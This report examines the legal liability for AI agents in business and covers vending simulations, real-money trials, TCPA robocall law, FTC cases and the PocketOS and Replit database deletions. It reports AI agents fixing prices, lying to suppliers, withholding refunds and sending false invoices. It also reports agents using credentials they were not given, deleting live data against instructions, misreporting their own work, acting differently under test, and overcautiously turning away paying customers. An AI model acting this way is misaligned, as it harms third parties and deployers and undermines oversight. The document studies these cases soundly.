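If Vendings and Stuff, the fictional company in the system prompt, had been real, it would have been legally responsible for all of these acts, because the law treats the software as its instrument. Price-fixing is the most serious. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices, as does Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In the US, prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and buyers who overpaid can sue for three times their loss.

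Agreeing to fix prices is itself the offence, so it would not help the companies in the July arena to argue that $2.15 was a modest price or that Sol undercut it at once. Sol's owner also could not have enforced the pact against a rival that broke it, because courts do not enforce cartels. Competitors in the United States may lawfully watch and follow each other's prices without an agreement. Opus 4.8 described its own conduct as "tacit price coordination", but the coordination was explicit because Opus 4.8 had sent a rival a message agreeing to the plan.

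Inventing a competing supplier's quote could be fraud. In common-law countries, the deceived supplier would have to show that the buyer knowingly made a false statement of fact to get a better price, and that the supplier relied on it and lost money as a result. In the United States, a scheme to defraud someone by email can also be the federal crime of wire fraud. A buyer may keep its highest acceptable price to itself, but claiming to pay $1.00 when the invoice says $1.35 is a false statement of fact. The supplier that matched Opus 5.5's fake price would have a good argument that it relied on the claim. Its loss would be the difference between $1.00 and whatever it would otherwise have charged.

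Knowledge would be the hardest element of fraud to prove, because no employee of Vendings and Stuff knew that the quotes were false. A court that followed *Quoine* might find no fraud unless staff had read the messages and left the agent running. The supplier could still claim negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, since a company that tells an agent to do whatever it takes and never checks its emails would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. In any of these cases, the claimant's lawyer could also cite the phrase "plausible deniability" in the audit log as evidence against the company.

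A supplier that delivers twice by mistake can usually recover the goods or their value through a claim for unjust enrichment, and a written policy of concealing such deliveries would make the buyer's position worse. A customer who gets a spoiled drink from a machine in the United States is normally entitled to compensation under the warranty that state law implies in a merchant's sales, whether or not an agent has promised it. An agent that falsely tells the customer a refund is on its way also commits a deceptive practice of the kind the US Federal Trade Commission and state authorities pursue. Nobody would sue alone over $3.50, but a company with thousands of machines could face a class action or a regulator, and its own agent's notes would record the savings.

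Software outside the model could have stopped most of this. An agent that buys and sells snacks rarely needs to write to competitors, so the company could block their addresses. It could also hold any email that quotes a past price until a program has checked the figure against the purchase records. In the coffee machine example, a cap on refunds would have kept the agent from paying too much, but an agent with a profit target may pay too little. The company could therefore have ordinary software approve every refund claim that meets fixed conditions, without involving the agent.

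### Does misconduct pay?

If lying and collusion helped agents make more money, companies that choose models by their results would tend to pick the worst-behaved ones. The table compares the average solo balances with the conduct that Andon and the press accounts describe.

| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, did not collude |
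| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in all six arena games, invented supplier bids, ignored refund complaints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived others and fixed prices |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices, lied to suppliers, withheld promised refunds |
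| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices, refused to join cartels |

Across models, higher profit did not go with more misconduct. The most and least profitable models in the table were both honest. Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8 but still lost to it in the arena. Neither model made the top ten on Andon's September leaderboard, where tenth place was $7,343. Small differences in the table mean little, because Andon averages only five or six runs and gives margins of error of $1,000 to $2,000 for most of the leading models.

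Individual lies clearly were profitable, though. Opus 5.5 got its soda for $1.00 because it lied. Opus 4.8, which did not deceive suppliers, accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained. Honesty may explain part of that difference, but Opus 4.8 also wired thousands of dollars to fraudsters, so it is probably a poor negotiator for other reasons too. Andon could measure the effect of honesty by running the same model with and without a rule against false statements. Until someone does, Astra's result is the best evidence that a deployer need not choose between honesty and profit.

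Deployers may still choose a less honest model because it is cheaper. A simulated year costs $810 in usage fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earns 93 per cent as much. After fees, Astra earns only about $380 more, and a company that compared only balances and fees might well pick Sol without learning that it lies to suppliers.

### Whether the models know it is a test

These simulations harmed no real people, and the models often identified the setting as simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Behaviour in a simulation does not necessarily carry over to real work, so a model that cheats simulated customers might treat real ones properly.

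Andon accepts that this awareness makes misconduct easier to rationalise. But the poker comparison does not explain two things Andon reports about Fable 5. The model described price-fixing as wrong even in a simulation, and did it anyway. It also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon tried to induce it to, although the insurer was no more real than the customers. If Fable 5 had treated the simulation as just a game, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon tentatively suggests that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect but commits those that are hard to detect, such as soft deception and quiet collusion. A deployer would not want an agent that behaves this way in a real business.

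A model that suspects a test may also behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They suggest that a model in a simulation may believe both that nobody real can be harmed and that its conduct is being graded, and that these beliefs can have opposite effects on its behaviour.

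*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Fable 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. For Opus 5.5 the figure was 36 per cent. Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse.

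Recognising the benchmark seems to have made Fable 5.2 timid on Vending-Bench 2. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model identified the test and recalled from the published paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It was partly right, since Andon does build in dishonest suppliers and refund demands. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40 per cent more than necessary for the same goods. Andon attributes only part of the low score to this reluctance to take risks, and also mentions weak bargaining and poor memory.

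A deployer therefore cannot learn from a simulation how often its agent would cheat real customers. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, says the company moved to real businesses because of this uncertainty (AI Engineer, 2026). Andon has since let agents run a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations.

### Trading with real money

The first real shop was Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025. To see how far the simulated results carried over to a real business, Anthropic had a Claude model, which the staff called Claudius, run a small shop in its office, with permission to stock more than the usual snacks and drinks. Claudius was too soft on its customers, letting employees talk it into discounts and selling metal cubes for less than they had cost. For a while it also told people to pay into an account it had made up. The shop lost money, as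 did a later one in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies where agents decided what to stock and how much to charge. The main danger of these older models was that they would give away the deployer's money, whereas several of the 2026 models were more likely to take money from other people.

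Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) offers direct evidence that agents also harm people outside simulations. The group gave each of seven models $300 and an unlocked computer, told them to make as much money as possible, and left them alone for 72 hours. Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then used the payment service Stripe to send strangers invoices for work it had never done. The agents' false invoices totaled $12,431. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them bulk email until one recipient complained publicly. The experiment earned nothing and cost about $360 in real transactions and $2,800 in fees for running the models.

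Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so the recipients lost little beyond some time and peace of mind. But they were third parties, and a company whose agent billed them could have faced fraud claims. A deployer could have prevented the invoices by letting the agent bill only customers with a confirmed order.

Andon Labs' own contest with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), had stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and ran five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the terms. Each business got $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, email and a browser. Agents could not contact strangers to sell to them. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses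 opened on 30 November 2026, ran for 77 hours and lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Fable 5.2's best customers were builders who needed energy-code reports for permits and families who needed a printed programme for a funeral the same day. The funeral business took $338 from two orders but lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. Every sale in the contest came through Google's advertising. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7 per cent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Even at the human rate, the same spending would have brought its five businesses about $1,640 in revenue, less than their costs of about $1,710.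 These losses exclude the cost of running the models, which was by far the largest expense in Bottleneck Labs' experiment.

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by profit because it did the least. It spent about $65 per business on advertising, declined to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon concluded that the model had calculated, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. Ranking agents by profit alone over three days rewards such caution, even though it would have left a deployer without the business it wanted.

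Neon finished tasks that the other models passed to a person, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date because it would be "a false statement about identity". Promises like Neon's led to the claim against Air Canada, and with more than one sale, Neon might have prompted a similar claim.

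No false invoices, bulk email or withheld refunds appear in the published results. This may be partly because Andon had set rules in advance that forbade cold selling and required easy refunds, while Bottleneck Labs had set no such limits. But the two groups also used different models, and with only 12 sales, the agents had few customers they could have mistreated. The agents also had little reason to fix prices, because the 15 businesses sold such different things, so we still don't know how these models would treat a real competitor. The $1,000 of capital limited what each business could lose, and the worst of them spent its earnings and only about half of that capital.

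## Sales calls, consumer protection and the US Federal Trade Commission

Andon Labs barred the agents in its real-money contest from contacting strangers to make sales, but many companies want agents for that purpose. The main legal hazard is that an agent will keep calling people who have refused. A false answer like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave usually harms one customer, who has to prove a loss. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), the main US law on unwanted calls, people can claim a fixed sum for every unlawful call even if they lost nothing. An agent can also make more calls in a day than a salesperson, so if it ignores refusals, it can repeat the mistake with every number on its list.

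The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in the 2025 financial year, nearly 1.1 million of them about robocalls (FTC (2026) testimony to the Senate).

### Consent and its withdrawal

The 1991 Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2024) noted that the Act defines neither term. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated human voices count as artificial. A company therefore needs a person's prior express written consent before using an AI voice to make them a sales call, unless an exemption applies. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the rule still applies if an employee is on the line and controls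 the voice so that the employee seems to be speaking.

People can withdraw their consent by "any reasonable method" that makes their wish clear, according to Kelley Drye's *Important Robocall Regulatory Updates* (2026). The company must then stop its robocalls and automated texts to them unless an exemption applies. A sales agent therefore has to act on "please don't ring me again" as well as on "stop". Language models are good at recognising such variations, but a model prompted to overcome objections may treat a withdrawal of consent as another objection to overcome.

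The FCC has delayed one part of the withdrawal rule until 31 January 2027. FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) covers people who reply "stop" to one type of informational message, such as a pharmacy's refill reminder. For now, the pharmacy does not have to treat that reply as ending its automated calls and texts on unrelated matters. The delay does not help a company whose agent keeps making sales calls to someone who has asked for those calls to stop.

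### What 6,000 calls could cost

Damages are $500 for each unlawful call and can rise to $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing. Suppose a company that sells home insulation uses an AI agent to call people who gave written consent on its website. In the first round, 2,000 of them ask it to stop. The agent records their requests but keeps these people on its list of prospects, and calls each of them three more times over the next two months.

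That makes 6,000 unlawful calls. The company could owe $3 million at $500 per call, or $9 million at $1,500 per call. The first round does not count if the company can prove that everyone had consented.

The difference of $6 million depends on what the company knew. Its agent's transcripts would contain every request to stop. The company could reply that no employee had read them, but this would be hard to maintain once someone had complained to its staff. Claimants still have to allege that the company knew. Garza reports for the property news site RISMedia that a complaint against the lender Liberty Financial alleged that the company knew it had no consent and knew, or should have known, that its messages were prerecorded. Manatt's *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive* describes a plaintiff named Blair who made no such allegation. The court dismissed his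 claim for triple damages but let the rest of his damages claim proceed.

Blair received three voicemails at exactly the same time on three separate days, all with the same generic sales pitch. The court considered this enough to infer that the calls used an artificial or prerecorded voice. A conversational agent that words each call differently would leave recipients with less evidence of this kind, so they might have to rely on the company's own records.

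An individual can also face a claim of this size. Duane Morris' *Nevada Federal Court Certifies A $3 Million Dollar TCPA Class Action* describes a case against Gaitan, an estate agent who sent 1,983 prerecorded voicemails to 983 mobile numbers in two days and had no record of anyone's consent. In March 2026 a judge allowed the recipients to sue as a class for up to $2,974,500, but did not decide whether Gaitan owed them anything.

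The insulation company could have prevented all 6,000 calls by making its dialling software check each number against a list of people who had refused. The agent should be able to add names to that list but not remove them. A persistent agent could then prolong a call, but it could not call someone again after they had refused.

### How courts treated the rules in 2026

In June 2025, the Supreme Court held by six to three in *McLaughlin v. McKesson* that federal trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the TCPA, as NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC’s Power* explains. A judge could therefore reject the FCC's view that AI voices are artificial, but that seems unlikely because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

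The requirement of written consent is more vulnerable. *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports that a federal court in Maryland held in March 2026 that the TCPA requires consent but not written consent. The plaintiff had agreed to calls when signing up for a dental plan by telephone. This reasoning could help companies whose agents have only spoken consent, but it gives them no defence for calls made after a person has withdrawn that consent.

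The TCPA also has do-not-call provisions, which apply to sales calls by people as well as machines. In a 2026 complaint against the company Zealthy, lawyers used these provisions to challenge repeated calls. According to TCPAWorld's *NO STOP* (2026), the proposed class consists of people who received at least two telemarketing calls within 12 months, including at least one after they had asked for the calls or messages to stop.

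Some courts have narrowed these provisions. In July 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled that individuals cannot sue under them over text messages, according to the law firm Burr & Forman. In September a federal judge in Florida held that mobile phone users are not "residential telephone subscribers" and so cannot sue under them (Maatman, Riley and Garippo, *Florida Federal Court Holds That The TCPA’s Do-Not-Call Provisions Do Not Apply*).

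These decisions help companies less if their agents speak. The restriction on artificial voices expressly covers mobile numbers, so the Florida ruling does not affect it. Companies whose agents send texts are in a better position, since a California court has held that a recruitment chatbot's texts were not a "voice" (Manatt's *Chatbot Not a ‘Voice’ for TCPA Purposes, California Federal Court Holds*). In the Seventh Circuit, a company whose agent keeps texting people who have refused may therefore face few private claims under the TCPA, even though the FCC's withdrawal rule covers automated texts.

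Claimants must also connect the calls to the company they sue. A man in Texas repeatedly asked callers selling solar products to stop, but in March 2026 a court dismissed his claim against the solar company Powur. He had not plausibly alleged that the unidentified telemarketers were acting as Powur's agents in the legal sense, according to Faegre Drinker's *W.D. Texas Dismisses TCPA Claims at Pleading Stage* (2026). A company that runs its own AI agent cannot easily use this defence, but one that hires a telemarketer to run it may try. A pending class action over alleged AI-voice calls for a Michigan lender, Mortgage One Funding, addresses this problem by alleging that either the lender or telemarketers working for it made the calls, according to Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026).

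### Air AI's promises to business buyers

The FTC can act against a company even if no customer sues. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the agency does not have to prove intent to deceive. A company whose agent falsely promises refunds therefore cannot defend itself by showing that no employee knew about the promises. The FTC also enforces the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which prohibits deceptive and abusive sales calls.

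The FTC's best-known case about AI calling agents concerns a vendor's promises to the businesses that bought them. In August 2025 the agency sued Air AI, five related companies and their three owners. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that they took about $19 million from entrepreneurs and small businesses. An "Access Card", which combined business coaching with software, cost $15,000 to $30,000. A licence to use and resell the calling agent cost $25,000 to $100,000.

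Air AI advertised an agent that could hold 10- to 40-minute phone conversations, sound like a real person and do "the entire job of a full time agent" without training or management. It also claimed that buyers could "instantly hire 100,000 reps". According to the complaint, some buyers never received the agent. Those who did found that it often could not place outbound calls to businesses, make appointments or record an email address, and they had to write answers in advance to every question a customer might ask.

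One licence holder spent months preparing to demonstrate an agent to a building company. The agent read aloud parts of its script that were meant to stay private, and it hung up on people moments after they answered. When asked something the script did not cover, it made up an answer, much as Cursor's support bot had. The licence holder concluded that he could not show it to the company.

The FTC also challenged Air AI's claims about earnings and refunds. Air AI's sales staff said that one recent licensee had taken $450,000 in the first 30 days, and a marketing video said that a single large client could bring in a million dollars a month. The company's contracts promised a full refund if, for example, a buyer had not earned double the price within six months, but Air AI rarely paid these refunds. In August 2024 one of the owners told several buyers that the company was out of cash, but it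 continued to sell licences.

The FTC's charges against Air AI concerned false claims, missing disclosures and unpaid refunds. None concerned an agent that refused to stop calling, although according to the complaint, Air AI's own sales operation "persistently" called, texted and emailed prospects. The case is therefore a warning to vendors about their advertising, but it offers little evidence of how the FTC would treat a deployer whose agent ignores refusals.

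The parties settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) records that the court entered the agreed order on 31 March 2026. It bans Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence. According to the FTC, the order includes a judgment of $18 million but suspends most of it because the defendants could not pay. That leaves $50,000 for consumers, about a quarter of a cent for every dollar the buyers allegedly lost.

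A deployer should test a calling agent before relying on the vendor's guarantees, because a vendor with no money cannot reimburse the deployer for the cost of unlawful calls. The FTC has continued to pursue exaggerated claims about AI. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026) reports that in August the FTC finalised penalties of $930,000 against Cox Media Group and two other firms for deceptive AI advertising claims.

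### Ferguson's tool comparison

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, discussed who should be responsible for AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He objected to describing agents as actors with wills of their own. If a tool does what someone tells it to do, he said, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He added that when companies had described systems escaping human control, audit trails later showed that the systems had followed people's instructions. He also suggested that the FTC could use its powers over undisclosed data breaches against AI developers.

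Ferguson was talking mainly about developers that instruct agents in security tests. In *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Hennis (2026) argues that the same logic applies to any company that gives an agent its task. On that reading, the insulation company is responsible for its sales calls, most clearly if it told the agent to keep calling until people bought something.

The comparison works less well if the company told the agent to respect refusals and it called anyway, because the tool was then not doing what it was told. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that an agent can break its instructions while staying within the access people gave it, so its power to do harm still comes from the company. Under the TCPA, the company could owe $500 a call whether or not it gave the agent that instruction. The instruction would mainly affect whether the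 violations were wilful.

Ferguson's remarks are not law, and they are compatible with his earlier caution about penalising the makers of general-purpose tools. Two years before the Austin event, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake consumer reviews. As Brinsa summarises his test, a company that sells a product with lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

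On the day of Ferguson's Rytr dissent, the FTC also brought a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do, and he supported it. He therefore distinguishes between misusing a tool, making false claims about it and merely supplying it. In his view, a vendor of calling software would probably not be liable just because one customer used it to harass people. The vendor would face a greater risk of liability if it kept supplying the software after learning that the agent ignored requests to stop.

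Ferguson has also been reluctant to regulate AI in advance. He told a House committee that "we address problems as they arise" (The Record, *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*). In April 2026 he told lawmakers that the FTC should not become an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

### The inquiry into AI companies

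By September, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code, and other incidents had come to light since July. On 30 September a senior FTC official said the agency would demand information and testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group the two companies had used to investigate incidents involving their agents. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* says the inquiry extends to other AI labs and calls it the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents.

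According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the inquiry reportedly covers the companies' safety controls for agents, their handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents acted outside the closed environments meant to contain them. Anti-hacking law is harder to apply to such incidents because it depends on a person's intent. The FTC can instead examine whether a company took reasonable measures to protect consumers' data or broke its public promises. The leading developers had agreed to voluntary safety standards at the White House the day before, and Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to watch whether the companies follow those standards.

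The reports do not mention sales calls, and the inquiry had not led to any published findings or charges when they appeared. The inquiry could still affect companies that sell or deploy calling agents. If the documents show that a developer knew its models tended to carry on after being told to stop, claimants and regulators could argue that it had reason to know the models would do the same on a customer's phone calls.

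## A coding agent deletes a company's database: PocketOS

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes got round a missing login by using credentials it found on the computer. Two months later, a coding agent running that model did the same at PocketOS and deleted the company's live database. PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. It was the deployer, Cursor was the vendor and Anthropic was the developer. Railway hosted the database and carried out the agent's command to delete it.

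### From a failed login to a deleted volume

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of its systems used for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which works like a hard disk. To do this it needed an API token, a long password that lets a program send commands to a hosting service, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed every other command, including deletion. Railway's system did not require confirmation to delete the volume.

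The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held live customer data, and the backups visible to PocketOS disappeared with it. The newest copy the company could still find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS got the firms working again from the old backup, but with large gaps in their data. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months no longer had accounts, although Stripe was still billing them.

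Some reports, such as Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), describe a 30-hour crisis. The figure comes from Crane's remark that after more than 30 hours Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. He was counting only up to the time he wrote, so the disruption lasted longer. According to Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway recovered the database within days and the customer was "back up with all their data". Cyber Security News also dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and the AI Incident Database gives 24 April.

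Railway confirms that it received the command with a valid token, that the agent had found the token on the user's machine, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Crane is the source for the failed credential and the token's original purpose. Only the agent's later statement explains why it treated the deletion as safe.

### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent quoted a rule against guessing, written in capitals with an expletive, and admitted breaking it. It said it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment, without checking this or reading Railway's documentation. It also said it had violated every principle it was given. Crane called the statement a confession, and most of the press coverage repeated it.

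A language model writes an explanation by continuing the text it has been given. Here that text included the agent's rules, its command, the result and a question from a user who had just lost a database. A different model that had deleted nothing could have written much the same confession if it were shown the same transcript and asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent's explanation may still be true, but its fluency and apologetic tone are not evidence that it is.

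Claude Opus 4.6 had also misreported its own work during training. Anthropic used another model to review several hundred thousand training transcripts and found cases in which Claude claimed to have used tools that had failed or that it had never called. In other cases, it answered confidently after noting doubts in its private reasoning. The transcripts came from unfinished versions of the model, so they do not show how often the released version misreports its work.

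Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an apology it writes afterwards. Anthropic found no important cases in which Opus 4.6's written reasoning misrepresented what it then did, but said its tools for checking this were limited. OpenAI concluded from its tests of GPT-6 Astra that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

The agent also overstated one point in its confession. The rule it quoted on destructive actions forbids destructive git commands, which change or erase a software project's saved history, so it did not literally cover deleting a storage volume. The agent reasonably argued that the deletion was far worse than a destructive git command. Cyber Security News dropped the word "git" and reported a ban on running any destructive command without approval.

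Investigators can use an audit log to check parts of the confession, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up where the volume was in use, but they can't use a log to confirm that it "guessed".

### Which failures were necessary?

The most obvious explanation is that the agent was too persistent. When the credential failed, it should have asked for help, but it carried on. Anthropic had seen the same model do this in internal use. When the model lacked a login for the code-sharing site GitHub, it searched for a token, found one it had identified as someone else's, and used it. On another occasion, it set a software option whose name warned that anyone who used it for anything other than its intended purpose would be fired.

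The same document makes the deletion look less predictable, though. In more than 100 simulated coding situations, some of which involved wiping data volumes, Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor. It did worse in tasks that used a graphical interface, where it often worked around obstacles without approval, even when its system prompt discouraged this.

Others blame the token. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed and PocketOS's token had the widest access available. Both can be right, because Railway offered tokens limited to one project and one environment, but none of the three kinds Abdelwahab lists was limited to a single purpose, such as managing web addresses. A token restricted to the test environment should still have stopped this deletion. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the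 choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

Railway's website also let customers restore a deleted volume for 48 hours, but a volume deleted through the API was lost immediately. Customers could lose data this way without an AI agent. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer removed the wrong volume through the same API command and lost live data, as antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as the API documentation said, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

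Railway kept disaster copies at another site, so the missing backups prolonged the disruption but did not make the loss permanent. Crane concluded that customers had no real backups because, according to the Railway documentation he quoted, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab said the API command made the backups look unavailable on the website.

| If this had been different | Effect on the deletion | Effect on the rental firms | Who could have changed it |
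|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had stopped at the failed credential | None would have happened | No disruption | Anthropic, Cursor |
| The token had covered only the test environment | Railway would have refused the command | No disruption | PocketOS, with clearer guidance from Railway |
| The API had allowed 48 hours to undo it | PocketOS could have reversed it | Probably a short outage | Railway |
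| PocketOS had kept a recent copy elsewhere | It would still have happened | A shorter outage and few gaps | PocketOS |

The rental firms' weekend disruption would not have happened if any one of these failures had been avoided. The 48-hour delay would have been the most useful fix because it works whether the mistake comes from an agent, a script or a tired employee. Railway introduced it for API deletions in the week after the incident, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) says it did so after seeing an agent delete a production database.

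Crane also wanted a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself. That might have helped, but people often approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. Anthropic published the figure to promote an automated alternative, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

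### Who could claim against whom

The rental firms' clearest claim is against PocketOS, because they had contracts with it, and blaming the agent would not be a defense. Firms that paid for accounts that no longer existed could ask for their fees back, and others could claim for lost business unless their contracts excluded it. A driver whose booking was lost would claim against the rental firm, which might then try to recover the cost from PocketOS.

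PocketOS could argue that Railway was careless to let one API command destroy a database when its website gave customers two days to undo a deletion. The earlier customer's loss would help show that Railway knew of the danger, if Railway had read the report in time. Railway would answer that the command came with a valid token, that its documentation called the deletion permanent, and that PocketOS had left a powerful password in an ordinary file. A court might well divide the blame between the two companies.

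Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants in US federal courts from using later safety improvements, such as Railway's quick repair, to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to fix things. A claimant may still use such a repair to prove that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes it. The German court in the Aesthetify case, however, did hold the company's later repairs against it.

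A claim against Cursor would depend largely on its marketing. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands which "could alter or destroy production environments". PocketOS would have to show that this was a promise, that it relied on it, and that the guardrails should have caught the command that deleted its database. Crane also says that in December 2025, after an agent ignored instructions to halt, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is meant to restrict agents to reading until the user approves. That would suggest Cursor knew its limits on agents could fail, but Crane does not say that his own agent was running in Plan Mode.

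The claim against Anthropic is the weakest. PocketOS used the model through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic covering this work. Without one, it would have to sue in negligence, and courts in many common-law countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss between parties with no contract or special relationship. The rental firms would face the same obstacle if they sued Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. Anthropic's February report could help either side. It shows that the company could foresee an agent using credentials it had not been given, but in it Anthropic also warned customers publicly and recorded tests in which the model had become more careful.

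Any damages would be smaller now that the data is back, because the remaining losses are mostly staff time, refunds and customers who left. The companies' contracts may also cap what each can recover. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but after the recovery Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS and Railway were working together to improve Railway's tools.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

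A similar deletion had attracted wide attention nine months earlier. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose service builds and hosts programs from written instructions. Lemkin had told the agent that a code freeze was in effect, a period in which nobody may change the software, but it deleted his live database anyway. The agent then reported that rolling the database back to an earlier state would not restore the data, but Lemkin tried a rollback and recovered it.

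Replit's agent is the clearer case of ignoring an instruction, because PocketOS's agent had no comparable order to leave everything alone. Replit's agent also falsely said the data could not be recovered, which could have led a customer to give up on data that was still there or overwrite it while starting again. Railway's website also misled PocketOS about its backups. Both cases suggest that a deployer should ask the hosting company what can be recovered and ignore the agent's opinion.

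Lemkin's agent later said that it had "panicked". It may have been saying what a person would be expected to say in its position, so the statement is not good evidence that language models can panic. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the service would automatically keep test and live databases apart. An agent working on the test database would then be unable to reach the live data, even if it ignored an instruction to freeze changes.

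Coding agents have continued to delete data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. Some toolmakers no longer rely on agents to avoid destructive commands. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma, which makes database software, left the reset command out of version 8 because coding agents "keep wiping production databases".

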